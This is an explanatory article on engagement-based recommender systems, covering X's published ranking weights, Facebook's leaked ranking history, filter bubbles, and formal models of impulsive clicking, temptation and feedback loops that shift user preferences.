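# Recommender systems that optimise engagement: filter bubbles, manipulation and the timing of suggestions

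## How recommender systems rank, and the four worries about them

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a particular user. They fill the main feeds of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X, and pick the films on a Netflix home page and the suggestions in an online shop. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query. This is useful because, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues note in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), people cannot search for a news event they have not heard of.

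Amazon launched the first widely known online recommender in the late 1990s ("customers who bought this also bought that"), and social media companies took up the idea only in the 2010s, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Until 2016, Twitter offered what people usually mean by a chronological feed, which showed posts that a user's followed accounts had written or retweeted, newest first. The volume of posts made such feeds hard to sustain. Instagram reported that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

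Most large feeds now use engagement-based ranking, where engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. The system predicts how likely the user is to respond to each item in each of these ways, and orders the items by a weighted sum of the predictions. Critics argue that these feeds narrow what people see, favour divisive material, change what people want and keep them scrolling longer than they would like.

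### One refresh of a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, so its "For You" feed is the best example. When someone opens the feed, the system looks up which accounts they follow and which posts they have recently liked, replied to and shared. It then gathers candidate posts. According to the description X (2026) published with the code, some come from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows, and others come from the rest of the platform. To find the second group, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a company blog's reading of the August 2026 version of the code, puts the combined pool at a few thousand posts.

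Filters that need little computation remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from accounts or contain words the user has muted. A larger model then uses the user's history to estimate, for each remaining post, the probability of every action the user might take. X's description lists fifteen actions. The platform wants most of them, such as liking, replying, reposting and following the author. The four it doesn't want are tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The August code has about sixty such predictions, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

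The predictions are based on how similar people responded to similar posts, and they are rough. According to Narayanan, users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are strong in aggregate, across millions of users and posts.

Next comes the sum that gives engagement-based ranking its name:

score(user, post) = Σ *w*ₐ × P(*a* | user, post)

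Here *a* runs over the possible actions, P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post, and *w*ₐ is the weight the company gives to the action. The model learns the probabilities from data. X says that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. That may be true of the inputs, but people still choose the weights, and in doing so they decide what the feed is for.

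The system then adjusts the ranking, mostly to make the feed less monotonous. In the August configuration, the first post by an author keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. Posts by accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. The system may move one post by a little-known author up to around fifteenth place, and it finally reorders the list to separate similar posts. It then takes the top 50, drops any that fail a check for spam, violence and similar problems, and shows 35. A refresh within the next three minutes may reuse the same pool of scored posts, so it can bring back much the same feed.

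### The weights, and what they do to two posts

In March 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula with its numerical weights. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), relayed the first reading, in which a like counted as much as half a retweet, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered as much as 75. A later reading, *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, puts a reply at 13.5. The lower figure is probably a revision, since Narayanan, in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), mentions that Twitter had already changed the file once since the release.

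Those numbers are now out of date. In January 2026 X published the code of a successor, which its owner, Elon Musk, described as "purely AI" driven since the previous November, according to Social Media Today. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the release "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The May 2026 version still gave the formula without the weights, which X added on 13 August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) has the fullest list, and *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the same values for the main positive actions.

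| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copy the link to the post | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Open an outside link | 0.2 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that the viewer will take a given action, and the formula contains no count of likes or reports already made. Many readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note to the code the next day to correct this. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so without a very large weight it would hardly affect the score.

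Suppose a recommender system has to choose which of two posts to put at the top of one person's feed. One is a photograph of an allotment in July, which this person would probably like and scroll past. The other is a jibe at allotment owners, which this person would be tempted to answer. The probabilities below are invented, and are higher than real ones to keep the sums readable. Dividing them all by ten would not change the order of the posts.

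| Action | Weight | Photograph: probability | Photograph: points | Jibe: probability | Jibe: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.020 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| **Score** | | | **0.148** | | **0.254** |

The jibe ranks first because of the weight given to replies, even though the person is five times more likely to like the photograph and four times more likely to dismiss the jibe. This can happen without anyone at the company preferring jibes. With these probabilities, the two posts tie when the reply weight is about 2.9, and the photograph ranks first at any lower value.

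The corrections can matter as much as the weights. If the jibe comes from a stranger, it loses a quarter of its score but still ranks first, with 0.190. But X also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for certain original posts by people the user follows who follow back. If the photograph qualifies, its score rises to 0.298 and it ranks first instead. Whether the formula favours provocation therefore depends on particular settings, which keep changing. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's notes on a release from around the end of November 2026, lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested", the latter's fourth change since August. Mick also describes new labels for posts that fish for replies. According to X's own text, predicted replies do not count towards the ranking of a post with that label, which would lower the ranking of some provocative posts, though Mick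 could not confirm from the public code that the rule was live. In October Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading a post, as IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

Facebook has a longer record of such adjustments, known mainly from documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked. In 2018 the company began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of the same type, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. Its stated aim was to show more from friends and family and less from media and brands. Resharing a post counted 30 times as much as liking it. In 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful content, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept the weight on comments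 high. Narayanan suspects that the 2020 weights also rewarded divisive posts, because they reliably draw comments, but the leaked documents mostly end too early to check this.

### Why engagement, and how it feeds back

Platform companies want advertising revenue and users who return, and some also want a decent reputation. A program can't use these goals to decide which post to show one person first at a given moment, because nobody can trace next year's revenue to that choice. It can use engagement, which the company can measure within seconds for every item on the screen, at almost no cost. Users who engage today are also more likely to come back and see advertisements, so companies knowingly use engagement as a proxy for their goals. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, then switched to expected watch time after misleading thumbnails became widespread.

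Engagement and revenue are less closely tied than critics sometimes assume. Stray and colleagues point out that subscription services depend on keeping subscribers, which current designs handle poorly, and that even services funded by advertising often use separate systems, with separate objectives, to choose content and advertisements. Commercial incentives still influence what companies deploy, however. In early 2021, Facebook trained a model to demote posts that surveyed users had called "bad for the world". The first successful version led people to open the app less often, and the company deployed a weaker one.

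Platforms also favour behavioural data that is easy to collect. YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs-up ratings and surveys because they had orders of magnitude more completed views. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos, mostly by swiping or pausing rather than pressing anything. Such signals capture impulse more readily than considered judgement, and researchers have built formal models of the conflict between the two.

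All this behaviour becomes training data, so each feed helps shape the data used to rank the next. Suppose the jibe goes to the top. More people see it than would have otherwise, some of them reply, and the system stores each reply as an example of how such people respond to such posts. The photograph, lower down, gets fewer likes than it could have. A model trained on that record will predict more replies to jibes. A user's latest actions also affect their next fresh ranking directly, as part of the history given to the model, while retraining changes the model itself more slowly and for everyone.

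Engineers try to correct for the distortion by adjusting for the extra attention that items near the top receive, and by deliberately showing some items of uncertain appeal to find out who likes them. It is harder to correct for the behaviour of creators, who watch which posts spread and make more like them. A former social media producer for Fox News recalled that the team would "intentionally post content that would be divisive" to collect comments. Ranking therefore affects which posts get made as well as the order they appear in. Published code cannot show how large this effect is, and Narayanan argued about the 2023 release that researchers have to study users and the algorithm together to find that out.

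### The filter bubble and the echo chamber

The feedback loop is the usual explanation for filter bubbles, but the worry about them is older than most of these feeds. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab imagined the "Daily Me", a newspaper filled with what its single reader cared about, and looked forward to it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned against the same newspaper in *Republic.com* (2001), arguing that citizens who filter out whatever they have not chosen lose the chance encounters and shared experiences that a democracy relies on.

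Eli Pariser, an American internet activist, gave the worry its present name in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). In one of his examples, two friends searched Google for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and one got investment news about the company while the other got news of the spill. Pariser argued that, while a reader of the Daily Me knows that the paper is selective, people do not choose to enter the bubble and cannot see what it leaves out, because software has inferred their interests from their behaviour.

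A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a user sees, caused by algorithmic personalisation. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear views they share, whether through their own choices, an algorithm or both. People often use the terms interchangeably, but either can exist without the other. Someone who follows only political allies and reads their posts in chronological order is in an echo chamber that no ranking algorithm created. Someone whose music service has stopped offering anything except 1970s soul may be in a filter bubble without being part of any such group. Switching off personalisation can end a filter bubble but may not change an echo chamber. Showing that a user sees mostly one side is not enough to establish a filter bubble; researchers must also compare this with what the same user would have seen without the algorithm.

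### Four separate claims

Any one of the four worries could be true while the others are false, but people debating them in public tend to treat evidence for one as evidence for all.

The worry that feeds narrow what people see is a claim about exposure. A system that predicts from past behaviour tends to offer more of the same. Penalties for repetition and deliberate exploration work against this, and a recommender can also show posts from well outside the accounts a user follows. Whether feeds narrow exposure overall has to be measured, and the answer depends on whether one counts topics, sources or political viewpoints.

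The charge of amplifying divisive content is that ranking gives divisive posts more reach. A feed can do this and still be varied, for example by showing provocative posts from all sides. The allotment example shows how this can happen, and the Facebook documents suggest that it has. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reported such a finding for X. Amplification must again be measured against a baseline, normally the chronological feed, which has its own biases, such as favouring whoever posts most often. Seeing more angry posts does not necessarily make people angrier, so effects on attitudes need separate evidence.

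A third claim is that recommendations change what people want. This would undermine the usual defence of engagement-based ranking, which is that people get what they choose. If a month of recommendations has altered someone's tastes, their later clicks are partly a result of the system's recommendations. Such a change is called a preference shift, and it can be harmless. People acquire new tastes from friends and teachers, and a recommender that introduces someone to jazz has done the same. The alarming version is user tampering, in which a system raises its own score by changing what the user wants instead of serving the wants they already had. A system could do this without anyone intending it, if users with certain tastes were easier to predict or to keep. The claim that recommendations change preferences is also the hardest of the claims to test, because it requires knowing what the person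 would have wanted without them.

Another worry is that feeds keep people longer than they want to stay. A feed that ranks by expected watch time keeps people for as long as it can, almost by definition, but that alone doesn't prove harm, since a good novel holds people too. To support the worry, a researcher has to compare people's behaviour with some other sign of what they want, such as a statement made in a calmer moment, a limit they set and then broke, or what they do when leaving becomes easier.

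### Choosing when to speak

Ranking decides which items come first but not whether any should be shown at all, so the feed will be full whenever the user opens the app. Sorting a list always puts something on top, however poor the candidates. In X's August code, even posts with a negative total keep a small positive score and their place in the order.

In other cases the system does decide when to show something. A notification interrupts whatever someone is doing, so the software must decide whether to send it now, later or never. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. A prompt to take a break does the opposite, putting a pause where the next item would have been. Companies can tune all of these for engagement, just as they tune the ranking, but whether a change raises or lowers engagement can depend on how long they measure it. Facebook found that sending more notifications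 raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, which is much longer than most platform experiments run.

Proposals to account for timing also meet resistance from the engineering culture that produced the ranking formula. Narayanan imagines someone suggesting to a Facebook engineer that posts about work should rank slightly higher in office hours and posts about parties in the evening. The engineer might reply that nobody at the company is entitled to decide that. Perhaps people secretly want to goof off at work, the engineer might say, and if they do want the new rule, the algorithm will discover it from their behaviour. This reply assumes that what people do at a given moment is enough to show what would serve them then. That assumption is weakest for a notification that arrives in the middle of a task, or a video that starts at one in the morning.

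## Models of why people click on what they do not value

The engineer in Narayanan's example relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's behaviour shows what they want. The economist Amartya Sen attacked this idea in the 1970s, arguing that nobody can work out a person's preferences from their choices without also drawing on introspection and discussion. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophy paper, applies Sen's objection to recommender systems.

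Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turned the objection into a mathematical model. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest would rather the host took it away. To separate this problem from corporate greed, they assume a company that wants only to make its users happy. The company can still misjudge what users want because it sees only their behaviour.

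### Two decision-makers in one user

The model divides the user into an impulsive system (system 1) and a deliberate one (system 2). The user meets a stream of items. If the current item appeals to the impulsive system, the user goes on to the next without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, the deliberate system weighs the next item against doing something else. The deliberate system also decides whether to open the app at all, allowing for the time the impulsive system is likely to waste. In the model, the user's welfare is only what the deliberate system gets out of a session.

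Four numbers describe the situation:

- *p*, the "moreishness" of the content, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive system.
- *q*, the "span", is the probability, after each item, that the user still has any use for more.
- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate system while that interest lasts.
- *W* is what the user would have gained by doing something else in the time one item takes.

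A session then has two phases. In the first, the user is still getting something from the feed. This lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. In the second, the user has had enough but stays until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive system. This lasts for *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. These items are worth nothing, and each costs the user *W* in lost time. Adding the two phases together gives:

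expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the second figure would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero. When *p* is zero, the second phase disappears and a longer span means both a longer session and a happier user, so ranking by engagement makes good sense.

### Two changes that look the same

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 3, and *p* and *q* are both 0.8 (these values are invented). The company tries two changes to its video feed. One adds clips that end by teasing the next clip, which raises *p* to 0.9. The other adds a wider range of good videos, which raises *q* to 0.9.

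| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items while interested | Items after that | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Teasing clips | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Wider range | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 16 |

Companies judge such changes by A/B tests, in which one random group of users sees the old feed and another sees the new one. Here, sessions would grow from 9 items to 14 in both tests, but the teasing clips cut the user's welfare from 6 to 1, while the wider range raises it to 16. Swapping *p* and *q* leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, so neither a larger test nor a closer look at the lengths would distinguish the two new feeds.

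This result might encourage the company to add more teasing clips. Sessions keep growing until *p* reaches about 0.91, when they average 15 items and the user's welfare is zero. Beyond that point the user quits altogether, even though every earlier test looked like a success. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the user always gains nothing from the feed with the longest sessions.

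However, moreish content can also be better content. Suppose *v* rises linearly with *p*, from 2 for items with no moreishness towards 3, while *q* stays at 0.8. Welfare is then highest when *p* is about 0.55 and sessions last about six items. Sessions are longest at a much higher *p*, when they last between 14 and 15 items and welfare is again zero. The company is right to follow engagement up to a point, but session lengths do not show where that point is.

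More engaging content can be worse for the user even when impulse plays no part. Someone with a dripping tap may need two clear videos, each worth 4, for a net gain of 6 after subtracting 1 per video watched. A padded series of five videos worth 2 each would keep the same person longer and leave a net gain of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. Where nothing is very moreish and all items have similar value, ranking by engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

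Other data could help tell the two new feeds apart. If the company asked people after each session how worthwhile it had been, users of the wider range would rate longer sessions more highly. With the teasing clips, average welfare would rise up to nine items and then fall, and a thirty-item session would leave the user nearly 6 worse off than staying away. The company could also count how many people open the app. Someone whose alternatives are worth 1.2 per item, instead of 1, would abandon the teasing clips but keep using the wider range. Adding a pause would also help distinguish the feeds, because it would shorten sessions most where impulse was keeping people there.

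### Inferring value from return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta proposed a recommender that learns what people value from when they come back. Kleinberg and colleagues' user either keeps coming or quits, but here the rate of visits can rise and fall. Each visit makes another more likely for a while, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely, and the statistical model, called a Hawkes process, is one that seismologists also use. The expected rate of visits at time *t* is:

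rate(*t*) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(*t* − *t*′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(*t* − *t*′))]

The sum runs over past visits, each at a time *t*′, and μ is a background rate. The first term in the brackets is the pull of impulse, and α₁ depends on how moreish this user found the items on that visit. The second is the pull of value, and α₂ depends on how useful the items were. β₁ and β₂ set how fast each pull fades, and the authors assume that impulse fades faster. In most of their simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so one unit of time after a visit, the pull of impulse has dropped below 2% of its initial strength, while the pull of value is at 37%.

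Only one pair of such curves fits a given total, so with enough visits the system can recover both and then rank by value alone. Agarwal and colleagues proved this under certain conditions and tested the method on simulated users, where it achieved the highest possible welfare. Ranking by engagement achieved little more than half as much when what made users want more conflicted even slightly with what they valued.

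The method would be harder to apply to real users. The proof requires that what the feed shows does not depend on when the user visited before, which is untrue of a feed that updates with every visit. One of the experiments used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. Someone who opens an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many, although a company could pool data from people with similar tastes. The bigger difficulty is that the method assumes the two pulls fade at different speeds. When they faded at the same speed, it could not tell moreishness from value. The model also leaves out long-term addiction, so if a habit brought someone back for months, the system would record it as value.

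Companies already use return visits in simpler ways. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that Pinterest used revisits as a signal and, in an online experiment with 24 million users, got more people to keep using the service over the long term. Returns are hard to learn from directly because they are infrequent, come late and depend only slightly on any one recommendation. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) therefore searches for behaviour within a session that predicts them. How people engaged predicted their return better than how much they saw. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied content both predicted that people would return, while several shallower signals' relationship with returning changed sign once the analysis allowed for the number of items shown. But these methods do not separate impulsive returns from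 considered ones. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company could raise its number of daily users by serving moreish content at every visit.

### Modelling temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, look at a different decision: what to watch, rather than when to stop. Each item has an enrichment value, which is what it is really worth to the user, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. The user picks whichever option has the highest weighted sum of the two:

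choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The options always include something outside the service. In the simulations, λ is typically about 0.25, so temptation counts for three times as much as enrichment. The table uses that weight with invented values.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 4 | 5.25 |
| Quiz show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Prank videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
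| Another app (outside option) | 1 | 7 | 5.50 |

If the service offers only the documentary, the user leaves for the other app and gets an enrichment of 1. If it offers the quiz show, the user watches that and gets 5. If it then adds the prank videos to the menu, the user picks them instead and gets 2. In ordinary models of choice, an extra option does no harm because people can ignore it. An extension of Kleinberg and colleagues' model leads to a similar worry about long menus. If each of ten thumbnails has a 10% chance of triggering an impulsive click, the chance that at least one does is 65%.

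The best recommendation also depends on what else the user could be doing. If the alternative is revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 3, its choice score is only 4.75. The user would choose any of the three programmes over revising, so the service would do best to recommend nothing.

Anwar and colleagues prove that a simple rule is optimal if the service knows all these values and how likely each outside option is. At each step it should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, counting what the user will get from the outside option if they turn the item down. In practice the service would have to estimate the values, and the method Anwar and colleagues suggest still depends on asking people questions. It uses ratings, on the assumption that people think harder when they rate something than when they choose it, and short surveys about how worthwhile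 people find their time elsewhere.

It beat four simpler rankings in simulations with 1,000 users. A further test used real film ratings from MovieLens, a public collection, but the authors simulated the clicks and used their own model to estimate how tempting each film was, so the test is weaker evidence than the real ratings suggest. They limit their claims to services such as Netflix and YouTube, where people choose what to watch. On a social media feed, a user has often consumed a post by the time they have seen it.

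### What it costs a user to steer a feed

Users can also try to train a feed themselves, by ignoring what they don't want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, worked out how far ahead they would have to look for this to be worthwhile. In one example, a listener wants calm music to work to but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. The listener decides deliberately whether to start one of the singer's songs, but impulse determines how long they keep listening. Because the service optimises for long sessions, it favours the singer. To get calm music, the listener has to turn down songs they would have enjoyed.

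If other users' tastes keep the singer as the default, turning the songs down pays only when the listener takes enough future recommendations into account. The number has to exceed:

*r*(calm) / (*r*(calm) − *r*(singer))

Here *r* is the reward the listener gets from each kind of music. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the listener has to look five recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 9, the listener has to look ten ahead. A listener who looks less far ahead plays the singer's songs whenever they come up, and the service keeps recommending them.

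A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes steering easier. The listener can then play some of the singer's songs and still show a preference for calm music. Suppose the two kinds of music are worth 10 and 8, the singer's songs hold the listener twice as long, and the effort of the click counts as a loss of 1. The required horizon then falls from 5 to 3.5. A "not interested" button could work this way, but Shirali's formula implies that it helps least with the most absorbing content. If the singer's songs held the listener ten times as long, even a click that took no effort would only cut the horizon to 4.6.

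The real burden may be heavier, because Shirali assumes that users know what rewards them and can always decline to start. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users often move on to the next item without deciding anything.

### The case for engagement

The best argument for engagement is that people return to what serves them. Cunningham (2023) reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that, in platform experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently stay with the service longer than people with chronological feeds. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, states that "increased retention should reflect greater consumer welfare". *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment that found substantial though uneven welfare gains from personalised rankings compared with a standard list of bestsellers.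 However, the experiment measured these gains as consumer surplus, which economists normally estimate from people's choices, so it probably assumes revealed preference.

Defenders of optimising for engagement can add that the alternatives are poor. Survey answers are scarce, which is partly why YouTube's engineers preferred completed views, and people can give answers that make themselves look better. *Recommendation and Temptation* describes how one of its authors ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. Simulations by Anwar and colleagues also give some support to optimising for engagement. When the outside options were, on average, more tempting and less enriching than the items on the service, ranking by clicks left users better off than ranking by their ratings, because it kept them away from those options.

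The two-system model supports part of this defence. Its users open the app only if they expect to gain, so a return visit is a sign that the feed is better for them than staying away. It is much weaker evidence about which of two feeds is better. In the worked example, the same person returns both to the original feed, which gives them a welfare of 6, and to the teasing clips, which give them a welfare of 1. Only people with better things to do leave. Retention can therefore look good while the feed gets worse for everyone who stays.

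The argument also requires people to predict their own behaviour correctly. Suppose the user of the original feed expects to waste four items per session but actually wastes thirteen. Each session then leaves them 3 worse off, and they keep coming back because they expect to gain 6. Some visits don't begin with a decision, as when a friend sends a video. Even if long-run retention is a fair measure, companies often don't use it day to day, since their teams often have targets for short-run engagement, as Cunningham notes.

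Better behavioural measures help, but they can create new problems. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) point out that optimising for time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They suggest showing people a summary of their past month's use and asking them to reflect on it before rating it, which might produce more considered answers than an ordinary survey. Surveys can also detect satisfaction that behavioural data don't show. For instance, many newsletter readers read only the headlines and never click, according to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025).

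Engagement data and surveys can be used together. Kleinberg and colleagues propose using a small amount of survey data to decide how far to trust the much larger record of behaviour. Cunningham also co-wrote *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which came out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms. It concludes that such signals have "much unrealized potential" for companies as well as users, although the quantity and quality of the data are serious obstacles.

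The models prove that a well-meaning company can run sound experiments, see every one succeed and still make its users worse off. They do not show how often this happens, which would have to be measured on each service. None of these papers measures moreishness on a real feed, and with a low enough value of *p* the same equations support ranking by engagement. The models also differ on which behaviour to trust as a sign of what users value. Kleinberg and colleagues treat opening the app as always deliberate, while Agarwal and colleagues treat it as partly impulsive. There is some evidence that what people click on does conflict with what they value. An experiment with phone time limits, cited in *Recommended Selves*, found clear signs of self-control problems, and in a study of Twitter, users were more satisfied with political tweets chosen to match their stated preferences.

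## Models and simulations of feeds that change their users

The models of temptation treat a person's tastes as fixed, but other models let recommendations change them. Because such changes are hard to observe in real people, researchers have mostly studied them with equations and simulated users.

### When interest feeds on itself

Someone clicks on a video about chess openings, likes chess slightly more as a result, and is then likelier to click on the next chess video. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when such a loop runs away. In their simulations, μ stands for a user's interest in an item or category, and it sets the chance of a click:

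P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

An interest of zero therefore means an even chance. Each time the item appears, the interest moves by a fixed step δ:

new μ = μ + δ after a click, or μ − δ if the user doesn't click

Suppose δ is 0.01 and the feed shows two people the same series of chess videos. One starts with an interest of 1 and clicks 73% of the time. The other starts at −1 and clicks 27% of the time. On average, the first person's interest rises by about 0.005 per video and the second person's falls by the same amount, and both changes speed up over time. After roughly 280 videos, the first person clicks 95% of the time and the second 5%.

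Jiang and colleagues call interest degenerate when its distance from the starting point is unbounded. They prove two theorems about an item that the user keeps seeing forever. The weaker one shows that interest will eventually pass any given level, as long as it always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and of falling when it is below. Even a coin toss that moved interest up or down would meet this condition. The stronger theorem, in which interest reaches an extreme and stays there, requires that the steps have a maximum size and that, far enough from the middle, the average push is outwards and larger than some fixed amount. The rule above satisfies this when δ is positive. If δ is negative, each click uses up some of the interest, so the push is back towards the middle.

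So the assumption about people determines whether interests go to extremes, and the recommender mainly affects how fast. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, each choosing 5 items out of 100 over 5,000 rounds. Random choice pushed interests to extremes most slowly. Two standard methods that balance trying unfamiliar items against repeating successful ones were faster, and soon served little beyond the same five items. A system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests was faster still. The fastest by far ignored current interests and ranked items by δ, the rate at which clicking on them would increase the user's interest. It also collected the most clicks in the long run.

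Adding a few random suggestions made the perfectly informed system push interests to extremes faster, because some of them were items whose appeal grew quickly. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed it down. A steady supply of new items helped more, since no single item then had to appear very often, but the two perfectly informed systems still pushed interests to extremes however fast the supply grew. Checking the model against the MovieLens film ratings gave results that depended on how interest was measured.

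Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, objected that this model leaves out much of how recommenders work. It assumes that every item is shown again and again, and that a click on one item gives no information about the user's taste for similar ones. Their model uses matrix factorisation, a common technique that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and predicts liking from how well the lists match. They assume that users like an item slightly more than the system predicts if they lean towards it, and slightly less if they lean away from it. When the system corrects its prediction, the user's taste moves a little further in the same direction, and they prove that neither the prediction nor the taste ever settles. The proof is sound, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the user's real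 taste is always slightly beyond the latest prediction.

Several of these authors worked at Facebook, where they also ran a three-week test on its video recommendations. They picked users for whom, over a week, an average of more than 25% of recommended videos contained borderline nudity. For about 37,000 of them, the system cut the scores of such videos to a tenth, while a control group of the same size kept the usual ranking. The first group saw fewer and fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The usual ranking had evidently been showing these users so much borderline content that it lowered their engagement. The test did not measure whether anyone's tastes had changed.

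### Boredom, and tastes with limits

People also get tired of things. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that interest without limit is implausible, and that modellers should start from effects which psychologists have measured. They wrote update rules for three of them:

- **Mere exposure:** people come to like what they see often. Each recommendation moves the user's preferences a fixed fraction of the way towards the recommended item.
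- **Operant conditioning:** people return to what rewards them. Preferences move towards an item that was better than expected and away from one that was worse.
- **Hedonic adaptation:** enthusiasm fades. Preferences drift back to a personal baseline, whatever the feed shows.

Laboratory evidence suggests that exposure to something can either increase or decrease how much people like it. In one experiment with pictures of invented products, each extra viewing raised a design's rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it.

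The three rules produce different patterns when a simulated recommender always serves the item it expects the user to rate highest. Users driven by exposure settle on that item. Conditioned users grow more enthusiastic about it until it is no longer better than they expect, then their enthusiasm collapses and another item later takes its place. With adaptation alone, all users' preferences return to their baseline. Preferences stay within limits under all three rules. Curmei and colleagues did not fit the rules to data from a real feed, so they can't say which effect is strongest there, but a company could look for these patterns in its records.

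They also built a recommender with "momentum", which suggests only items that lie in the direction the user's tastes have recently been moving. With exposure-driven users, it beat a standard recommender on both engagement and the variety of items consumed, because it steered users around the catalogue. A feed may therefore have changed someone's tastes even if their viewing history is varied.

### Users who narrow by themselves

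*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) simulates users who come to choose a narrower range of items even though their tastes don't change. The users don't know how much they will enjoy an item until they try it. An item's value to a user is the sum of the user's own taste for it and an appeal that everyone shares. Similar items tend to have similar values, so trying one helps a user predict the value of others like it.

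In a small example, four films are arranged in a ring by similarity, with A next to B and D and opposite C. The user at first expects a value of 0 from each, then watches A and enjoys it, for a value of 0.5. If the effect on the user's expectations halves with each step around the ring, they now expect 0.25 from B or D and 0.125 from C, so they choose B or D. If A had disappointed them, with a value of −0.5, they would expect −0.25 from B or D and −0.125 from C. A user who cares only about the average would then choose C, but a sufficiently cautious one would still choose B or D, the films most like A, because they can predict those values better.

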